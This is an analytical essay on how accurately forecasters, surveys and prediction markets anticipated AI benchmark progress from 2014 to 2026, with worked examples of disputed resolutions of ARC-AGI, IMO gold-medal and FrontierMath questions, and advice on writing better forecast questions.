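| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at higher reasoning settings with the Standard harness, but the setting hardly mattered with the adapter, presumably because Astra no longer had to rebuild its understanding of the game from notes. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

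Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher figure. The harness clearly accounts for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but her title goes too far, because Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with either setup. Sol had scored 38.3% with much the same two settings five weeks earlier, and 7.8% with the organisers' own harness.

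Anyone who predicted in March 2026 that the record would be 60% in September was almost exactly right on one harness and 40 points too low on the other. The forecasting question would have had to specify which harness counted before either existed in its present form. The organisers treat the Standard result as the one to compare across companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their caution that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

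OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that ARC Prize had confirmed a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio doesn't name the harness. The model's gain would be a tenth of a point if it was tested on the Provider Adapter, and more than 37 points if it was tested on the Standard harness.

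In September 2025, Manifold traders gave a 30% chance that somebody would claim the ARC grand prize before January 2027. A closed model's score of 100% does not settle that question.

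## Disputes over how bets and forecast questions were settled

After OpenAI and Google announced gold-standard results in July 2025, one Manifold market resolved yes and another resolved no. A real-money market on Polymarket about an AI gold medal drew 929 traders and about $1 million, and its last "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent. The three markets had different rules about what counted as a gold medal and who would decide.

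### Price and recognition

A market pays out when somebody rules that the event happened. Let E be the event itself and R a ruling that it counts. Then

P(yes) = P(E) × P(R given E).

The probability traders give an event is roughly the market price divided by the chance that the judge would recognize the event if it happened. If a market stands at 10% and the judge has a 50% chance of accepting a success, the traders think the event is 20% likely. If that chance is only 25%, the same price implies 40%. This ignores the chance that the judge mistakenly says yes when the event hasn't happened, which is usually tiny.

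Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as the price. A reader who takes the price as the probability of the event will therefore tend to underestimate how much progress traders expect.

Before the 2025 Olympiad, a trader on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets put the chance of an AI gold medal at 30%, compared with 70% on Manifold. Another replied that the real-money markets were "probably about an open source AI". If both groups of traders thought an AI was equally likely to win gold, the real-money traders saw a 30/70, or about 43%, chance that the win would count under their markets' rules. This is a rough estimate because the two groups may also have disagreed about the AI's chances of winning gold.

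### Built before the contest, or by the end of the year

In February 2022 Christiano summarised his bet with Yudkowsky as being about an AI "made before the IMO" that wins gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. The two versions could settle the bet differently if a company builds a model in the autumn and tests it on that summer's problems, whose solutions are online by then.

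Traders noticed the gap in early 2025, when OpenAI's new reasoning models looked strong enough to try the 2024 IMO problems. One argued on Manifold that a gold score on those problems should settle the bet, as long as OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen them. Another answered that a model built after the 2024 contest couldn't meet the condition "built before the IMO". Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would judge only the 2025 contest.

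The market's owner had a looser rule. He would resolve the market to yes if either bettor acknowledged a success, after waiting for them to confer. If each bettor independently had a 70% chance of accepting a borderline case, there would be a 91% chance that at least one accepted it and a 49% chance that both did. Manifold had also opened a cash version of the market, but closed it because its criteria were "not really good enough" for a cash market.

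Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long clarification on Manifold. Its main conditions were these:

- **Built before the IMO.** The software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and somebody had to have chosen the version to use. A company couldn't try a hundred systems and report the one that won.
- **Contamination.** If the attempt came less than a week after the contest and nothing suggested that the company had adjusted its system, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. After a longer delay he would become more suspicious.
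- **Time.** The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. If a company gave no time for its failed problems, he would assume that it had divided the time equally among the problems still unsolved.
- **Credit.** Only complete solutions counted. With a gold cutoff of 29 points, a machine would therefore need five solutions, though a human could get there with four and one point of partial credit.
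- **Form.** Proofs could be in ordinary language or a formal one. In ordinary language the system could write many candidates but had to hand in one.

He also said he would have raised his forecast from 8% to about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

The July results met these conditions as far as anyone outside the companies could tell. Both announcements came within five days of the last exam paper, and Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. But the one-week allowance could have caused trouble, because companies working with the IMO had agreed to stay silent until 28 July, twelve days after the last paper. If Google had kept to that date, Christiano would have had to rely on its word about when it made the attempt.

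His rule against repeated attempts applied within a company, so if a hundred companies each tried, one success would be enough. Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, described a related problem, in which teams that do badly silently withdraw. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of gold, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%, and the public might hear only about the winner.

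### When contamination decided the outcome

Manifold's market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that people unaffiliated with the developer had been able to run the model. The OpenAI and Google systems were internal, and MathArena's tests of public models had found none close to gold, so the market's creator resolved it to no on 29 July.

A trader objected that a new paper had obtained gold-level results from a public model, and that people should have time to try clever prompts. The creator replied that the paper had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that once the solutions are public, a researcher can unintentionally nudge a model towards them. He offered to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts brought one of these models to gold or near it on the 2026 problems. This is a good test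 because nobody could have tuned the prompts to problems that didn't exist yet.

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a private bet with Michael Vassar, dealt with contamination by quoting and adopting a Metaculus rule that the problems must come from the most recent IMO at the time of the attempt. The bet dropped Metaculus' requirement that the AI be open source, and it named Zvi Mowshowitz as judge in case of disagreement. One reader wanted to exclude any AI that had trained on earlier contest problems too. Others thought that unreasonable, since human contestants practise on them, though one pointed out that a machine, unlike a student, could read every olympiad problem ever published.

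### Which problem was the hardest?

Christiano's separate 4% forecast, about the "single hardest problem", used a fixed rule to identify that problem. He would have preferred to choose it after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The hardest problem was taken to be problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Problems 3 and 6 were the natural candidates because the IMO describes the planned order of difficulty as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

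In 2024 the second exception applied. A trader on Manifold noted that problem 6 was a functional equation, which olympiads class as algebra. Under the rule, the hardest problem was therefore problem 3, a combinatorics problem that DeepMind's systems failed to solve, instead of problem 6, which they solved. Someone choosing the hardest problem from the contestants' results would probably have picked problem 6, and the two bettors could then have argued about whether Christiano had lost. DeepMind's systems would still have missed the time limit, since some problems took them days.

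The rule caused no difficulty in 2025. It named problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither company's model solved.

Readers had found a different weakness in the rule within days of its publication. A machine can prove in one line some inequalities that take a human hours, so if such a problem landed in the hardest slot, an AI could win without much ability. One reader thought this made an AI more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win a gold medal. Christiano put the chance of such an inequality appearing in one of the four contests at roughly 10%, and the chance that a serious effort would solve it at 50%. Together these give 5%, more than his 4% forecast for the whole event. He offered to accept the loss if an AI won this way, though he called it "a bit of a technicality".

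### A million dollars on two prizes

Polymarket's rule began with the question of whether "any AI gets a gold medal" at the IMO by 31 December 2025. But "yes" required one of two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

The IMO Grand Challenge proposed that the AI receive each problem in the formal language Lean and answer with a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. The AI also had to be open source and public before the first day of the contest. OpenAI's and Google's models were closed and wrote ordinary prose. The AIMO Prize instead requires human-readable solutions. According to *About the Prize*, its $5 million grand prize goes to the first AI that reaches the gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved, and winners must follow a protocol for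 sharing their work publicly.

One of these sources, the Grand Challenge, was barely active. In November 2024, in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, a thread that Rute (2024) began on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it "basically an inactive idea". Its founder, Daniel Selsam, had lost interest after deciding that informal mathematics was the way forward. Rute added that AlphaProof wouldn't qualify for the AIMO grand prize because it wasn't open source. A trader could therefore have learned eight months before the contest that a closed model from a large company would probably satisfy neither source.

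On the day Google announced its IMO gold medal, the same forum discussed whether it counted. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, doubted that it did because the model was proprietary. Another participant suggested relaxing the rules, since they had never become official and the IMO itself had verified the solutions. Thaman answered that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards, and Buzzard said the challenge was "absolutely" intended to require theorem provers and open-source methods.

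After July, P(E) was close to 1 for anyone who accepted the announcements, so the price reflected only the chance of recognition. Traders who had bought "yes" because they expected AI to do well were right about AI but lost their money. They would have some grounds for complaint, because the first sentence of the rule suggested that doing well would be enough. But the last sentence was clear, and paying them would have been unfair to the traders who had read it.

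Polymarket then opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* with the same two sources. In about June 2026 "yes" traded at around 82 cents, which implies at least an 82% chance of recognition by organisations that hadn't recognised the 2025 results. But the price was weak evidence of anyone's considered view, because only 99 people had traded, mostly in trades of a few dollars. By late August, after that year's contest, Polymarket showed a chance of between 15% and 22%. Doubts about the models' ability can hardly explain such a low price, because models had reached the gold standard a year earlier.

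The open-source requirement is also why Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after July 2025, with an estimate of 15 August 2026. Its title states the restriction, so readers are less likely to mistake the forecast for one about AI in general.

### A cost limit and a new test set

Ryan Greenblatt's Manifold market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* allowed closed models but had a cost limit roughly in line with the ARC leaderboard's $10,000 cap. Greenblatt warned in the rules that he wasn't sure how to apply the limit to a private model without a published price.

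OpenAI's o3 then produced that case. Its cheaper version scored 83% on the public tasks, two points short of the required 85%. The more expensive version passed 85% but cost far more than the limit, so the answer for 1 January 2025 resolved to no. One trader regretted trading on the news before "reading the fine print".

The cost limit was reasonable, since a score achieved at thousands of dollars per puzzle is a poor guide to what people can use. But anyone who wanted to know when AI would first reach 85% at any price needed a market without the limit.

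In March 2025 the ARC Prize organisers moved their grand prize to the harder ARC-AGI-2 set. Under its rules, Manifold's question *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* then depended on the new set, and would have switched again to any "officially designated successor". One trader who had bought "yes" asked whether only a score of 85% on the new set would now win, and complained, "If so that's crap!"

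The market seems to be older than these rules, because a comment on it discusses a closing date of 31 December 2024. If so, its owner added the new set after people had already bet. One argument for the change is that the title was about the prize, and the organisers decide what wins it. But a trader who had estimated how soon programs would solve the old puzzles now held a bet on puzzles that o3 could hardly solve. In September 2025 the market stood at 8%, which reflected both the difficulty of the new set and the prize's ban on closed models.

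### A calculator on the MATH test

In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3% on MATH using GPT-4's Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. A reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether the score counted, since the text of the Metaculus question didn't seem to exclude it.

The ban on calculators for Barnett's question, about the best MATH score by 2025, dated from a comment posted in early 2022, and Steinhardt's questions may not have included it. The ban made sense because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which takes little mathematical ability, and because the human scores used for comparison came from people without calculators. MMLU was different because many of the exams behind it allow calculators.

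Forecasters who answered in 2021 couldn't have known about a rule from 2022. The rule also affected when a forecast came true. The median forecast from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 80% for the end of 2024, and a model with a code interpreter passed that score sixteen months early. The interpreter result came too late to affect the June 2023 question, so no payout depended on it that year.

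### How to write a better question

Most of these disputes were foreseeable, and a few habits would have prevented them.

1. **Try the rule on a result that already exists.** Applied to AlphaProof in 2024, Polymarket's rule would have rejected a closed system even with a perfect score.
2. **Check that the source still operates, and name a substitute.** Greenblatt did the second part well. He would also accept a score from the main ARC contest if nobody submitted to the public leaderboard, unless there was a clear reason to think it wouldn't carry over.
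3. **Set two dates.** The first is when the developer must have fixed the system, and the second is the last day for reporting the result. One rival Olympiad market on Manifold allowed a month for reports, which was long enough for the IMO's embargo.
4. **Fix the version of the test.** Write down whether a replacement counts before anybody bets.
5. **Put limits on money, time, attempts and tools in the question itself.** A cost limit also needs a price list, because the same computation can have several prices.
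6. **State a score where possible.** Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) calls medals "a fickle metric". A fixed score at least doesn't move with the contestants' results, although an easy paper makes it easier to reach.
7. **Appoint a judge without a stake.** Exact procedures can misfire, as the "hardest problem" rule nearly did, and a judge can handle cases that nobody imagined. But traders then have to guess the judge's mind, so the judge should answer questions early.

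A better version of the Polymarket question might read: "Will any AI system, open or closed, score at least 35 of 42 points on the 2027 IMO problems, with 4.5 hours for each day's paper and no internet access? The developer must stop changing the system before the first paper and publish one solution per problem within 60 days of the last paper. A named judge will mark the solutions, or a named substitute will if the judge hasn't ruled within 90 days."

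Polymarket could run a second question on whether the AIMO organisers will award their grand prize for a performance that meets the first question's conditions. Dividing the second question's price by the first's would give the traders' estimate of the chance that a performance meeting those conditions wins the prize.

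## Annual surveys of benchmark forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Annual surveys avoid the bias of judging forecasts only on startling results, because their organisers write the questions before anyone knows which benchmarks will jump. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. OpenAI announced o3 partway through, on 20 December. The leaderboard ranks 413 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Of these, 138 forecast before the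 announcement and 275 after.

Most respondents were fairly new to AI and expected fast progress. Epoch AI reviewed the results and found that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Result minus median |
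|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | Solve 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | Do everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Solve hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

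On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.

Epoch AI judged the median forecast close on every benchmark except Cybench. When it wrote its review, the OSWorld result was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error, so Epoch AI's judgment is too favorable for OSWorld. Still, the largest error in the table is about half the size of the Hypermind crowd's first-year error on MATH.

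More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, meaning ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. The share that did contain it ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration, though everyone was forecasting the same five results.

Some of the results are also less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its first and last scores come from largely different tests.

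### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suggested two reasons why the forecasts were too low. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many others thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would bring scrutiny.

The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the median forecast's 27-point gain to the correct record gives 72%, still 10 points below the actual result.

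The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They argued that the test suited the new reasoning models, that companies tuned their models for it, and that steeply rising scores usually reach the ceiling quickly. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. One possible reason is that all the models Epoch had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one model to do slightly better than all of them combined.

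o3 also gave some respondents a misleading baseline. OpenAI reported 71.7% for it, but on the basis of the best of five attempts at each problem. The survey allowed only one attempt, and by that rule the December record was 62%.

Some of the highest-ranked forecasters overestimated progress. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished 10th overall but was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected faster progress. His colleagues Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st) made the same error on RE-Bench, their least accurate forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, finished third although she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

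The same people's revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had again supplied an old starting figure, $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But the many respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would still have forecast too little with the correct figure, since even tripling it gives only $19.2 billion.

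### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath is a benchmark that Epoch AI built for OpenAI, which has access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, and a typical one takes an expert hours or days. The record was 2% until OpenAI said that o3 had scored about 24%.

The 40% median forecast for this benchmark was almost exactly right. The median among people who forecast before o3 was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3's score passed it within weeks. The median among those who forecast after o3 was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. The combined median was close because the two groups erred in opposite directions and about twice as many people forecast after o3 as before.

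Part of the later group's error came from its baseline of 24%, which OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch AI's measurements would decide the question, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

Others overreacted more to o3. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in February 2025, with the middle half of the distribution between 52% and 78.5%. The result was below that range. In May, the writer who later reviewed the forecasts for Epoch AI had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable, since about three quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. The writer later blamed relying too much on those difficulty levels and on o3's sudden rise. After Minerva's jump on MATH, by contrast, Hypermind's crowd had raised its forecasts too little.

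Having seen o3 still helped across the whole survey. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall and 8th among the 138 early respondents, so 33 of the 275 later respondents (12%) finished above him, compared with 7 of the other early respondents (5%).

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

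The first survey asked about FrontierMath when the record score was 19%. By then Epoch AI was calling the original problems Tiers 1 to 3 to distinguish them from a harder Tier 4.

| Deadline | Experts' median | Median expert's 25th to 75th percentile | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% |

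The 2025 result of 40.7% was just below the median expert's 75th percentile, so the typical panellist had considered a score that high plausible. But three quarters of the experts had given medians of 37.5% or less. The panel did worse than the AI 2025 respondents, although it had about half a year's more information. This may be partly because the panel's starting figure was 19%, while the later AI 2025 respondents had seen 24%.

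In the experts' written reasons, one optimist thought FrontierMath scores could rise as they had on MATH, reaching 70% or 80% by 2028. Pessimists argued that good training data was scarce or that the period of rapid improvement was over. A mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they replicate patterns in language while advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity.

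Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which matched the 2030 forecast and means the 2026 record can't be lower than 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

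A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the score rested on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that some model gets lucky grows with the number of models tested. The forecast still looks too low, especially for 2030, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much. Forecasters also knew that the question was about the best score, so they should have allowed for a lucky one.

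### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 6% to 98%

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, with 50 problems that can take experts weeks or months. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score at launch, 6.25%. A few dated forecasts survive from the following year, all from small markets on Manifold. In the table, "by" before a date means that the odds are from that date or earlier. The medians assume that the traders' probability is spread evenly within each band.

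| Date of odds | Deadline | Median | Other odds | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 October 2025 | End of 2025 | About 19% | 50% on a score of 10–20% | 18.8% on 21 December 2025 |
| By 23 February 2026 | End of 2026 | About 64% | 4% on 90% or more | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| By 9 May 2026 | End of 2026 | About 68% | 4% on 90% or more | 97.6% in September 2026 |

The first forecast, from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, was excellent, although it covered only two months. The other two come from Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which copies a question in the 2026 edition of the survey. Its traders expected the record to more than triple within the year, and it rose about fivefold. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the 97.6% score, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics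 has fallen!* (September 2026). If the score stands, the 4% forecast gets a log score of −4.6 bits.

The test had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems. A model can't get credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the maximum score on the old set may have been well below 100%. Some of the rise could therefore come from the corrections, and measuring how much would require scoring the same model on both sets.

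Manifold's rules allow an updated problem set if it is comparably difficult, so traders had been warned that the problems might change. Metaculus instead annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question with a September 2026 deadline that covers four benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra presumably does at least as well on the easier tiers. If so, the record on those tiers has passed the expert panel's median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The panel's 25th to 75th percentile range for 2030 reached 93%, so the typical expert considered such a score possible by then, and the panel was mostly wrong about how soon it would happen.

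### The 2026 survey and the length of tasks

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, and entries closed on 25 January. Most of its questions can't resolve before the end of the year. Cotra published her own forecasts on 14 January, and some of them can already be compared with interim results.

One forecast was for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. The best model stood at 154, the record had been growing by about 15.5 points a year, and Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, two points below her forecast with three months left. Extending the trend worked for the index in the same year that it failed for Tier 4. An average of many benchmarks moves more smoothly than any one of them, because the timing of a jump on a single test has little effect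 on it.

Cotra's forecast of how long a software task AI could complete looked too low within weeks. METR, a research organisation where she now works, measures the 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. The longest time horizon on record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), posted about ten months before that deadline, she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

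Three forecasters at the AI Futures Project had also been too optimistic about particular benchmarks in 2025, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months.

METR may be unable to settle Cotra's forecast. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cotra had already written in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

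Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the expert panel forecast a stricter version, the 80% time horizon. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two, more than seven months before the end of the year.

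The experts' forecast implies about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. By 8 March, Manifold traders expected faster growth, and their odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* had a median of just under four months. At one doubling every four months, 1.5 hours would become more than six hours by the end of the year. The comparison is rough, because one new model can double the record at once and the next may add little.

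The panel also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the May record, which would take less than a year even at the slower rate. The experts and the public must therefore have expected a marked slowdown, unless many of them answered before the May record came out and didn't revise their forecasts.

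### Forecasts for general AI

Forecasts for more distant events remain cautious. The same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

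Metaculus users expect general AI sooner, but under different definitions. On 26 July 2026 the site listed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Nobody can score these dates yet. A forecaster could expect AI to master benchmarks quickly and general AI to arrive late without contradiction, because people disagree about how much they can infer from a benchmark score about the other things general AI would have to do. Epoch AI makes this point about the forecaster Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away.

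## Whether forecasters systematically predict too little

Forecasters expected too little progress in most of the episodes described so far. But many of those episodes are well known because scores rose faster than people expected, so they can't show how forecasters do in general. Question sets written before the results came in are a fairer sample. On those questions, forecasters have usually underestimated AI benchmark scores but often overestimated other things, including other measures of AI progress.

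### Sixteen forecasts

The table lists dated forecasts from each episode. "Too little" means the forecast gave too low a score, too late a date or too small a probability for the progress that occurred. For each jump, the last column gives the main cause if observers could identify it.

| Date | Forecaster | Kind | Forecast | Result | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Remark to a journalist | Program beats a Go professional in maybe 10 years | October 2015 | Too little | Method and scaling |
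| March 2016 | Good Judgment Open | Crowd | 65% that AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | It did | None clear | Method and scaling |
| December 2018 | Mohammed AlQuraishi | Trend, on a blog | Protein score of about 85 by 2022 | 87 in 2020 | Too little | Mostly method |
| September 2021 | Hypermind crowd | Paid contest | MATH: 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too little | Mostly method |
| September 2021 | Hypermind crowd | Paid contest | MMLU: 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | Too little | Mostly scaling |
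| September 2021 | Hypermind crowd | Paid contest | Adversarial CIFAR-10: 70.4% in June 2022 | 66.6% | Too much | No jump |
| December 2021 | Metaculus | Crowd | 90% that an Alphabet company wins the next protein contest | None did | Too much | No jump |
| February 2022 | Paul Christiano | Public challenge | Under 8% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too little | Unclear |
| July 2022 | Jacob Steinhardt | Blog post | MATH: 73% in June 2023 | 69.6% | Slightly too much | Method and scaling |
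| 2022 | Superforecasters | Paid tournament | 2.3% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too little | Unclear |
| June 2024 | François Chollet | Interview | Doubts 80% on ARC within a year | 87.5% in December 2024 | Too little | Mostly method |
| December 2024 | Manifold | Market | 49% that somebody claims the ARC grand prize by end of 2025 | Nobody did | None clear | No jump under the prize rules |
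| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 respondents | Survey | SWE-bench Verified: 88% in 2025 | 80.9% | Too much | No jump |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 respondents | Survey | Cybench: 62% in 2025 | 82% | Too little | Unclear |
| Mid-2025 | Expert panel | Survey | FrontierMath: 31% at end of 2025 | 40.7% | Too little | Unclear |
| By February 2026 | Manifold | Market | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 64% at end of 2026 | 97.6% in September 2026 | Too little | Unclear |

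Ten of the sixteen forecasts expected too little and four expected too much.

### Why hand-picked cases lean one way

The sixteen forecasts show that people didn't foresee these particular jumps, but not that forecasters generally predict too little, because the forecasts were selected for the jumps that followed. If forecasters made 1,000 unbiased forecasts of benchmark scores, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 67 scores would beat the forecast by 15 points or more. Someone who later collected sudden breakthroughs would find mostly those 67 cases, in which the forecasts were too low by 19 points on average. About 67 other scores would fall at least 15 points short, but few people write about benchmarks on which little happened.

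Grading forecasts before they are all due has a similar effect. Katja Grace's 2022 survey of AI researchers looks like the clearest case of underprediction on record, but Alexander graded it before any milestone could have been late. By June 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none later, but the earliest median date was 2024. The survey still contains good evidence of underprediction, because about three months after it closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

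Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for that year five months before it ended. She had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At first she thought this was clearly wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Early grading can show that a forecast like this is wrong but can't confirm it, because the event could still happen before the year ends.

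### Counting errors in sets fixed in advance

The next table counts benchmark questions from four sets, including only those whose deadlines have passed. It leaves out the Olympiad question, which could resolve only once an AI had won gold. It also leaves out the expert panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, which proved too low within weeks but would have taken a year to prove too high.

| Question set | Too little | Almost exact | Too much |
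|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, June 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, end of 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2025 survey | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expert panel, end of 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 2 |

If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high and the questions were independent, at least nine of the eleven would be too low about 3% of the time. But the questions aren't independent, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and better language models raised nearly every score in the table. The evidence for a bias on language-model benchmarks since 2021 is fairly good, but it comes from something close to a single run of unexpectedly fast progress. The second-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which the table omits because they cover the same two tests, were more mixed. Hypermind's crowd was too low on both, while Metaculus was too high on MATH and too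 low on MMLU.

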